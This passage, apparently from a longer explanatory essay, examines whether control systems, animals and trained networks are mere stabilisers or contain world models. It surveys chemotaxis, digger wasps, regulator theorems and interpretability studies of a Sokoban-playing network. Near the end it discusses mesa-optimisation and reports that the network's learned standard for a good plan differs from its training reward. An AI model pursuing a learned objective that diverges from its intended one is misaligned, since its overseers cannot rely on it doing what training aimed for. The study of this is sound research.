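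For this to work, the cell has to respond to changes in concentration and ignore the level itself. Receptors on its surface produce a signal that makes tumbling more likely, and food molecules quieten them. Over the next few seconds, small chemical tags called methyl groups build up on the receptors and make them active again. In a simple model, one enzyme, CheR, adds tags at a constant rate R, while another, CheB, removes them only from active receptors. If A is the receptors' activity, the number of tags changes at the rate

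R − B × A,

where B is the strength of CheB. The number stops changing only when A = R/B, and the amount of food doesn't appear in that formula. Say R is 1 and B is 2, which makes the set point 0.5. If a burst of food knocks the activity down to 0.2, tags build up at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and they keep building up, more and more slowly, until the activity is back at 0.5.

This is integral action, the same method that gets a heated room all the way to 20°C. The tags hold the running total of past errors. Because the total takes time to catch up, it also serves as a memory of how much food there was a few seconds ago. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* attributes the cell's ability to sense change over time to this integral control. The receptors also become less sensitive as food becomes more plentiful. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control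 for Synthetic Microbiology*, the cell therefore responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 10 to 11 should have about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

In 1997, Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler used a computer model of the chemical network to argue that a cell can return to its old activity without evolution having tuned all its enzymes to exactly the right levels. When they randomly changed all the model's parameters by a factor of two, more than 80% of the resulting models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation.

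Uri Alon and colleagues tested the idea on living bacteria in 1999 by varying the amount of CheR from about half to about 50 times its normal level. The cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt both changed a great deal. But after a large dose of attractant, the cells still returned to within a few per cent of their previous tumbling rate. The formula predicts this, because changing R moves the set point without making it depend on food. In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that the model's robustness came from integral feedback, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* later built on this result. Such a loop contains a model of the disturbance it cancels, in a formal sense used by control theorists, though the loop doesn't predict anything.

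*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests, however, that truly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that nearly perfect adaptation may be good enough for them. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, note that the loop guarantees a return to resting activity only if the input stays constant, but a swimming cell keeps changing its own input. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, point out that most bacteria have a more complex version of this pathway than *E. coli* does.

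The feedback loop in *E. coli* holds the activity of the cell's own receptors steady. Temporary errors in that activity affect the cell's tumbling in a way that makes it drift towards food. To anyone watching, the cell looks as if it wants food, and some biologists write about the "intelligence" of microbes, in quotation marks.

The difference shows when a chemical fits the receptors but isn't food. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swam towards substances it couldn't digest, and that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose were still attracted to it. A cell near a small patch of food will also tend to stay there, even if a much richer patch lies across empty water. To set out across the gap, it would need a way to represent food it hasn't yet met.

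### The wasp and her cricket

The best known example of a mindless loop in an animal is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young to eat. She leaves each cricket at the entrance, goes in to look round, comes back out and drags it inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was in the burrow, she fetched it back to the entrance, then went in again alone. He repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

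*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this anecdote became a standard example in cognitive science. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in 1963 without naming Fabre. Douglas Hofstadter then coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly for thirty years.

Fabre reported mixed results. At a different colony of the same species, the wasps caught on after a few attempts, some sooner than others. The next day, at another site, he found a wasp that he could fool every time. Wooldridge's apparent source also mentioned contrary evidence, in the same paragraph as the forty repetitions. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tried the experiment on a related wasp over several days. That wasp stopped making the extra inspections after four moves on one day, four on the next and seven on the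 last.

The largest test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different positions each. Twelve repeated the inspection all fifteen times, while ten broke the pattern and took the prey in. Another five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so the trip isn't superfluous for them.

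In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a wasp that breaks the pattern behaves as though she can learn from the failure of her last attempt, though they allow that she may just have slightly less rigid reflexes. Brockmann's results can be explained without learning. A wasp that skipped the inspection at random one time in 25 would have a 54% chance of getting through fifteen trials without skipping it. Of the 22 wasps that either finished the trials or broke the pattern, 12 (55%) finished. Random skipping at that rate is a less likely explanation for the Peckhams' wasp, which broke the pattern quickly on all three days.

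Another experiment, by Gerard Baerends and his wife, gives better evidence that these wasps are more than stabilisers. They studied a species that tends several nests at once and visits each one to check on the growing larva. They used artificial plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp adjusted how much food she brought according to what she had found on a single inspection, and the effect lasted the rest of the day and sometimes into the next. Her behaviour therefore depended on stored information about a nest she couldn't currently see. This is much more than a thermostat does, though it doesn't show that she predicts anything.

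Keijzer suspects that people keep retelling the cricket story partly because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely, which makes her suddenly look like a machine. If so, an onlooker can underestimate an animal because one of its routines is easy to exploit, which is the opposite of the mistake Braitenberg described.

### Ants that walk in a circle

Loops can also go wrong in a group when every member follows its rule correctly. Army ants are nearly blind. Each worker follows the scent trail left by the ants ahead of her and adds her own scent. With enough ants doing this, a colony can raid a forest floor without any ant having a map, though an onlooker would say that the column wants to get somewhere.

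Sometimes a group loses contact with the rest of the colony and its trail bends round to meet itself. Each ant then follows the one ahead, and every lap makes the scent stronger. About a century ago in Guyana, the naturalist William Beebe found one of these ant mills that was 1,200 feet round. An ant took about two and a half hours to complete the circle, and the column kept going for two days while the dead piled up along the route. It ended when a few workers happened to stray off the trail and the survivors followed them.

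### Where the searching happened

Straying from the trail helped the ants for much the same reason that random switching helps the homeostat. A system that can't predict where its present behaviour leads can still get out of trouble by doing something different, provided it has enough time and the failures don't destroy it first.

Most of the competence in these examples came from an earlier search. Watt and Braitenberg worked out their designs before any device ran. Bacteria, wasps and ants evolved theirs through natural selection, as the many variants that worked badly left fewer descendants. These evolved mechanisms rely on regularities that held in the past. For example, substances that fit a bacterium's receptors are usually food, and an ant's trail usually leads somewhere useful. When a regularity fails, the mechanism carries on as before. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about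 the feedback loops in an animal's body, which kept its ancestors alive but can kill it in a new environment.

The homeostat is a partial exception, because Ashby didn't choose its final wiring. Ashby (1956) argued that if a designer lets a machine use information from its own experience, it can eventually show more "design" than the designer put in, with the environment supplying the rest. This is true of the homeostat's wiring, but not of its limits or the settings available on its switches, which Ashby fixed in advance. If none of the 390,625 combinations of settings is stable, the switches will keep turning.

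How far a stabiliser can get therefore depends largely on how many kinds of situation the earlier search covered. Teschner watched digger wasps on sandy slopes, where caterpillars often slide away from the burrow without an experimenter moving them. One wasp lost her caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

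## Theorems: what a good regulator must contain

Two decades after building the homeostat, Ashby published a theorem that seems to count against a very successful system being only a stabiliser. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who wants to control a complicated system well must model it. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

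Their proof supports much less than that. Later theorems come closer to supporting it, and the most recent ones limit what a system could do without any information about the effects of its actions.

### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a system whose state varies, a regulator that acts, and an outcome that depends on both. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if it is equally likely to be either of two values.

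Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and a heater can run high or low. In cold weather, high gives 20°C indoors and low gives 12°C. In mild weather, high gives 28°C and low gives 20°C. A regulator that runs the heater high in cold weather and low in mild weather always gets 20°C, so the entropy of the indoor temperature is zero. If it always ran the heater high, it would get 20°C half the time and 28°C the other half, so the entropy would be one bit.

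Now suppose the heater can run high on either gas or electricity, with the same result. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose the fuel on cold days does just as well as one that always burns gas, but the coin toss adds unnecessary complexity. Without it, the weather alone determines what the regulator does. More generally, the theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

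To prove it, Conant and Ashby suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another when the system is in the same state. It could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. If an optimal regulator uses different actions in the same state, they must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it could use just one of them with the same result.

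They call this function a model of the system, but the rule "high when cold, low when mild" carries no information about how heaters warm rooms. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thought their paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied its input would count as a model of the system.

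A commenter on Wentworth's post also objected to entropy as the measure of good regulation. If streets tend to fill up with garbage, a regulator that tries to clean them will succeed on some days and fail on others, while one that does nothing gets garbage every day. The idle regulator produces less entropy, so it counts as "good". Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby meant only that a good regulator keeps things regular, and never claimed that this makes them better. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it makes the theorem much less useful for understanding how brains keep animals alive.

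The theorem is also of little use for understanding thermostats. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. In their example, a cow's brain makes her muscles and liver produce more heat if her blood cools. But when an experimenter blows freezing air past her, her blood warms without cooling first, because nerves in her skin have already detected the cold, and the simple feedback loop is only a backup. They said their theorem also covers feedback, but according to Wentworth it is trivial in that case.

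### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. In his version, information arrives in two batches. The regulator keeps only what it stores from the first batch and is penalised for storing more. The second batch determines which task it must perform.

Suppose a caretaker looks at the evening sky and leaves a note for a colleague, who will find out in the morning which job needs doing. If the only possible job is lighting the boiler, which is worth doing when frost is more likely than not, the note can be a single word. But if there are many possible jobs, each worth doing above a different chance of frost, the note for a 30% chance has to differ from the note for a 40% chance, because some job may be worth doing only above 35%. If every two probabilities have some job's threshold between them, the note has to give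 the probability itself. The shortest such note leaves out everything else, such as the shapes of the clouds.

Wentworth proved more generally that the stored information must match the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after seeing the first batch of information. Wentworth lists four conditions: the regulator decides optimally, its information comes in stages, it stores no more than it needs, and the later information can select among a rich enough set of tasks. A thermostat has a single task and needs to store almost nothing, so the theorem does not require it to contain a model.

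A neural network looks like a better candidate. The training data come first, the parameters store something about them, and later inputs set the task. One commenter suggested that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks would therefore build and use internal models. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would require setting up the problem carefully. Real networks aren't optimal and store more information than they need, so the theorem gives a reason to expect a model in them but doesn't prove that there is one.

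### Getting the room to 20°C

Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states informally that a good controller "incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate ..." it has to track.

With the proportional heater, the room settled at 16°C. Now add integral action, and let I be the heating that comes from the running total of past errors. With 0°C outside, the room's temperature changes at the rate

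0.4 × (20 − T) + I − 0.1 × (T − 0),

and I itself changes at the rate

0.04 × (20 − T).

The room can settle only at 20°C, where I stops changing. There the proportional term is zero and the room loses 2 degrees an hour, so I must equal 2. If the room starts at 16°C with I at zero, it reaches about 18.1°C after ten hours and 19.5°C after a day. If the outside temperature later drops to −10°C, the room dips to about 18.4°C within five hours and then climbs back to 20°C as I rises to 3.

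This running total is called an "internal model" only because, with no input, it behaves as the disturbance does. Once the room is at 20°C, the error signal is zero, but the heater must still supply exactly 2 degrees an hour, so some part of the controller must produce a constant output with no input. I does this because it keeps its value when the error is zero. The heat loss it cancels is also constant as long as the weather holds. I contains no description of the house. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) points out that an integrator needs no calibration, and in a leakier house the same one would settle at a higher number.

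A model of constants doesn't help with a disturbance that keeps changing. If the outside temperature swings by 5 degrees either way every 24 hours, I always lags behind. With the numbers above, the room swings by about a degree either way, slightly worse than with the proportional heater alone. To cancel the swing completely, the controller needs an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period. It would then turn up the heat in the evening before the room had begun to cool. Despite this apparent foresight, the controller would still be a stabiliser, if only just, because it would have no information about what would happen if it left the heat off and would not compare options.

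The principle has a narrow scope. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classic proof covers linear systems whose laws don't change over time, with disturbances of a known type. The proof also requires perfect regulation that survives small changes in the system, so it doesn't apply to a controller that only has to keep a room within a degree or two of its set point. Nonlinear systems need extra assumptions, and no equally complete result exists for them in general.

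Some philosophers and mathematicians think "model" is too grand a word here too. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define an internal model so loosely that systems which don't use one still qualify. If so, neither is evidence that agents need internal models. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that the model in their version of the principle is a mapping an outside theorist draws between two systems, not a mechanism within one of them.

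This objection is weaker against the integrator than against the rule about cold and mild weather. The integrator's running total, I, is a real quantity in the controller, and anyone who has the figures for the house can calculate the outdoor temperature from it as 20 − 10 × I. When I is 2, it is 0°C outside, and when I is 3, it is −10°C. So the controller carries information about the weather, but the weather is a disturbance, and a world model needs information about the effects of the system's own actions.

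### What an observer can read into a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that the model may exist only in someone's interpretation, and prove a much more general theorem on that basis. Their agent has an internal state that determines what it does and may change with each sensor reading. An observer decides which situations count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good situations that it and its environment never leave once they are in it.

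The theorem is that an observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its environment. The agent updates these beliefs consistently as it acts and senses, and according to them its goal is always satisfied.

An on/off thermostat shows how little this takes. Suppose the room warms by 1°C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1°C per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting from 19°C with the heater on, the room goes to 20, 21, 20 and 19°C, and the cycle repeats. If the heater is on at the start of a step, the room must be at 19 or 20°C, and if it is off, the room must be at 20 or 21°C.

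An observer can therefore say that a thermostat with its heater on "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20. One step of heating should make that 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater goes off, and if it reads 20, the heater stays on. The belief that goes with "off" allows for 21 and the belief that goes with "on" allows for 20, so the beliefs are never wrong.

Virgo and colleagues stress that these beliefs and the goal belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Some of the beliefs are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can give it only one belief, which stays the same whatever happens to the door. A detective is at the other extreme, because she can't solve the case unless her state changes with every clue. Machines like Braitenberg's vehicles fall in between. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must always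 begin by building a model. Their own proof covers only systems that move in discrete steps without randomness.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini instead counts a regulator as good if the record of results is less complex with the regulator on than with it off. Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that prints the record. A year of temperature readings that are all 20 can be printed by a much shorter program than a year of irregular readings.

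Ruffini then asks how much information the regulator and its world have in common. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator reduces the record's complexity. Let M be the number of bits that a description of the regulator would save in describing the world. Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable and proves that, given the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). If Δ is 1,000 and M is 980, this bound is 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the constant. A large Δ therefore counts against any explanation in which the regulator shares little information with its world.

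Ruffini uses a home thermostat to compare this with the internal model principle. An ordinary on/off thermostat fails under the principle because it has no integrator and the temperature keeps cycling around the set point. It passes under his own criterion because a regular zigzag is easier to describe than an indoor temperature that varies with the weather. He credits the thermostat with a very compressed model, which reflects that heating warms the room, that rooms change temperature gradually and that the weather usually does too.

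This doesn't mean that better regulation always requires a bigger model. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, and a thermostat's rule fits into a line or two of code. Yet in changeable weather, it may reduce the complexity of a year's temperature record by thousands of bits. By Ruffini's measure, such a large reduction from such a short rule is extremely improbable, but thermostats are common. The criterion also seems open to the objection about garbage in the streets, since a device that kept the house at a steady 5°C would score very well. Nobody can compute the exact complexity of a record, so Ruffini suggests using ordinary file compression as a stand-in.

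### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Apart from Wentworth's theorem, these results all concern a regulator with one fixed job. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could come from agents that simply sense and react. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines this claim for agents that can do many different jobs.

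The setting is a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other. A world model here means an approximate table of those probabilities, which is enough to predict the results of any series of actions.

Someone then gives the agent a goal, which is a sequence of things to bring about or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success is at least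 90% of the best possible agent's. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

The paper proves that an investigator can recover the table of probabilities just by giving such an agent goals and watching its first action. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and the investigator wants to learn this figure from the agent. She gives it two ways to succeed. It can press a green button, and succeed if the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes. Or it can press a red button, and succeed if the door then opens more than k times in ten pushes.

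When k is 2, the red option has a 62% chance and the green one 38%. When k is 3, red has a 35% chance and green 65%. So a perfect agent presses red for every k up to 2 and green from 3 upwards. The investigator sees it switch at 3 and estimates the door's probability as 3/10. An agent with a δ of 0.1 would have to make the same choices, because in each case the worse option's chance is much less than 90% of the better one's. The homeostat's method of trying things until something works would be useless here, because the first button pressed settles which option counts.

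If the true probability is p, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with a δ of 0.1, this comes to about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so for goals of depth 10,001, the error is again at most 0.02. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, which an imperfect agent may not have learned about at all.

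Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They trained the agents on records of random wandering through a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

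By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has only immediate goals, which it must achieve with its next action, even a perfect agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probability of any given transition. Roughly, such an agent only has to rank its actions, and it can do that correctly without knowing the probabilities. A thermostat is much closer to this kind of agent. It can be set to many temperatures, but each setting only requires it to warm the room now or to stop.

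In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in the world must have learned which things cause which. The table of probabilities isn't always enough to work this out, so adapting to new surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones.

### Agents that toss coins or can't see

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but this involves a trade-off.

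For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could toss a fair coin whenever the investigator offered it two options. It would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would carry no information. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the odds differ enough, so the investigator can learn from which option it chooses more often. The estimate is less accurate than for an agent that never randomises, but it still improves with depth.

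The extension to hidden states is harder to believe, because it covers worlds in which every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The goals also have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and only the choice of the first button takes any judgement. The theorem therefore shows that a blind agent needs the right odds for its first choice, not that it can find its way around. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to the agent's observations, a perfect agent in such a world wouldn't need a model, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

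Cifuentes also proves a stronger version of the original theorem. The agent needs to be good only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, rather than at every goal up to a certain depth. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original's 1/√n.

### A model, but no goal of its own

If superintelligence includes the ability to do a wide range of long tasks, these theorems count against the idea that feedback alone is enough. A system with that ability would have to contain information about the effects of its actions, and a thermostat contains almost none. But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy (its whole pattern of responses) encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

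A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem without ever predicting anything. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one, so the table may count too, strange as that may seem. But it would be impractically large. By Cifuentes's formula, even a world with two states and two actions has on the order of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ goals of depth three, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Any real agent that handled them all would have to work out its answers from something far more compact. A model that it consults is the obvious candidate, though this is a judgement about what is practical, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

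The theorems give even less support to the idea that a capable system must have goals of its own. In each of them the goal comes from outside. Conant and Ashby chose low entropy as the standard of success, an engineer sets the dial, and Virgo's observer decides which situations are good. Ruffini argues that a regulator behaves as if it were minimising the complexity of the record, but he adds that this is only a way to represent its behaviour and that the regulator needn't be solving any such problem. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) suggests that intelligence is a kind of good regulation without purpose, but offers no proof.

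Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as the missing third member of a family that includes planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning takes a world model and a goal and works out a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and works out the goal. Their method takes a policy and its goals and works out the world model. It can't also discover the agent's goals, because the investigator has to supply them. The theorem also doesn't rest on coherence arguments, which try to derive a utility function from the consistency of an agent's choices.

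However, the theorem defines competence as achieving whatever goal someone assigns, so its agents are goal-directed by assumption, and it does not prove that a system can be highly capable without goals. While an instruction stands, such an agent wants the outcome in Soares's behavioural sense. The theorem does not cover what the agent does when it has no instruction. The definition would fit an agent that sits still until someone gives it a goal as well as one that pursues a project of its own between instructions.

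## Trained networks examined from inside: planning that nobody programmed

Researchers have to trace a trained network's internal computations to find out whether it uses a model of its world before it acts. They have done this most thoroughly for a small network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

### A game with no way back

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull a box or fit between a box and the wall it touches, so a box against a wall can only slide along it, and a box in a corner is stuck for good. If that corner isn't a target, the player can no longer win, although the game continues.

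This makes Sokoban hard for a stabiliser. Suppose a controller treats the distance from each box to the nearest target as its error signal and always makes the push that shrinks it. It will solve some easy levels but fail if a box first has to move away from its target, or if a parked box blocks the way for another. Trial and error like the homeostat's is no better, because one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

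Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It is called DRC(3,3) because it has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It carries internal activity forward from one move to the next. The network learned by reinforcement learning, earning 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and losing 0.1 for every step. The designers gave it no planning algorithm or description of the rules, but they hoped it would learn to plan and chose a flexible architecture that would allow it to.

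The early evidence came from behaviour. When the researchers gave the network several extra steps to process the opening position before moving, its success rate rose by 4.7%. A set of simple reflexes shouldn't benefit from extra time on an unchanged position, so the result suggested planning. It wasn't proof, because a network with memory might just need time to settle, as the arms of Watt's governor do.

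### Reading the plan before the moves

Researchers can look inside a network by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the network's internal activity. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC(3,3) and probed the activity belonging to each square of the grid. The probe predicted which way a box would next leave that square, if one ever did. It got at least 90% of box moves right 50 steps before they happened.

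Early in a level, the player often walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses points and achieves nothing visible. The researchers found that the network's plan improves during these circles. At the start of a circle, the probe's predictions scored 51% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without a circle. The score then rose about 60% faster per step than at other times. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that were penalised less for standing still than for moving, and these increasingly stood still instead of circling.

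Much of the benefit of extra time came from avoiding premature moves. On levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network's activity to change its plan. Edits meant to produce a particular new direction worked about half the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked. Edits that would have got a box stuck against a wall tended to fail. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually found a better plan and followed it. In Soares's behavioural sense, the network wanted the boxes on the targets quite robustly.

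In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They tested the last condition on 200 specially built levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. The network normally took the short one. The researchers added the pattern for "never step here" to the short path, and a pattern pointing down the long path to its first square. Depending on which layer they edited, the network took the long path and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect about 30% of the time. Similar edits to the route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time.

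The evidence that the network evaluates plans was weaker because it came from watching examples. In one, the probe first showed a direct route for a box, then a longer route that worked. Plans seemed to grow from the boxes and the targets at once and meet in the middle, which computer scientists call bidirectional search. Bush and colleagues couldn't yet say what produced this.

### How the network builds a route

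*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque and three colleagues, gives much of the answer. The network stores its activity in 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. In one channel, for example, a high number might mean that a box will move down from that square. Anyone can therefore read the plan directly from these channels, without a probe.

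To test whether the path channels matter, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 of them, which cut the share by 41.3%.

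A route begins when the network detects a box or a target and raises the activity on squares next to it. Small sets of weights, called extension kernels, then spread this activity from square to square. If "right" is active where a box stands, a forward kernel activates "right" on the next square along. A backward kernel extends the route from the target back towards the box. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 7 of the same row, so the box has to move right from each of columns 2 to 6. The forward chain fills in 2 and then 3, while the backward chain fills in 6, 5 and 4, and the two join up. Other kernels make turns, but their weights are smaller, so a chain goes straight unless something stops it.

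Walls stop the route from extending by putting negative numbers on the path. The kernels that extended the route then carry these numbers back along it, erasing it square by square until they reach a junction where the route can take a different direction. In one 20×20 level, the route from the target ran up a dead end, and the network had to abandon it. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

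If two directions are both active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and soon only the stronger one remains active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. Separate long-term channels protect plans for later. If one box has to cross a square to the right and another has to cross it downwards afterwards, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over.

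The network finally copies the box's route into channels for the player, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. Other channels pick out the immediate next move. Editing these next-move channels produced the move the researchers wanted about 99% of the time. Editing the channels for box routes worked 86.3% of the time. Editing those for the player's route worked 53.2% of the time, partly because the player's route has no effect while the player is pushing a box.

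The researchers also used this understanding to fix a failure. The network had been trained on 10×10 grids, and its plans faded out after 10 to 15 squares on a 40×40 version of the dead-end level. When the researchers strengthened the weights that maintain and spread its activity, the network solved the level, but strengthening them too much left the plan stuck in a loop. Four other networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, also developed the same kinds of path channel, extension and competition.

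Each of these operations is about as simple as the wiring of a Braitenberg vehicle, since a number on one square raises or lowers a number on another. But they work on squares that the box hasn't reached. The extension kernels encode what a push does, so they are part of a world model, which the network uses before moving. Because the network can use a wall's position to correct a mistake before the player makes it, DRC(3,3) isn't a stabiliser, even though it steers very well.

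### Is there a goal in there?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and presents the network as a model organism of mesa-optimisation, which researchers can study much as biologists study fruit flies. A mesa-optimiser has to score its options against an internal objective, so the next question is where DRC(3,3) stores those scores.

According to the researchers, the pattern of active squares in the path channels gives the route, and the strength of the activity rates it. Targets add positive numbers, obstacles add negative ones, and the stronger direction wins the competition.

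This rating differs from the reward used in training, which deducted 0.1 points per step and so favoured shorter routes. The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes, but only because the chains take less time to meet. If each chain grows by one square per round, a route of 7 squares takes about four rounds to complete and a route of 13 takes about seven. The researchers removed this advantage by inserting two partly built routes of those lengths, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one, even though it required six more pushes. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. It seems to favour whichever route it can finish planning first.

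There is a good case that the network searches, because it starts several routes, drops those that run into walls and settles on one before the box moves. It is less clear that it compares options against an explicit goal, since it never compares the totals of complete plans. It compares only directions on a single square, and a quirk of the weights breaks ties in favour of going down over going right.

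In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the plan with the highest value, and they couldn't find any representation of a plan's value. Everyone who wrote the later paper had also worked on the earlier one. They have since found competing routes and the mechanism that chooses between them, which is a good reason to prefer their later view about search.

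Whether the network has an explicit goal is more doubtful, because no part of it has been shown to encode "boxes on targets" in a form that the rest of it reads. That aim is spread through the weights that make targets a source of positive activity, much as a simple thermostat's set point is built into its switch. DRC(3,3) is a mesa-optimiser if this counts as representing an objective, but not if the term requires a separate objective that the search uses. Either way, the network's standard for a good plan differs from the one its training rewarded, so the 2019 worry about learned objectives has come true in a harmless form.

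### Chess without a search program

Evidence from chess seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching through possible sequences of moves. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading search-based program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates.

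The largest version reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

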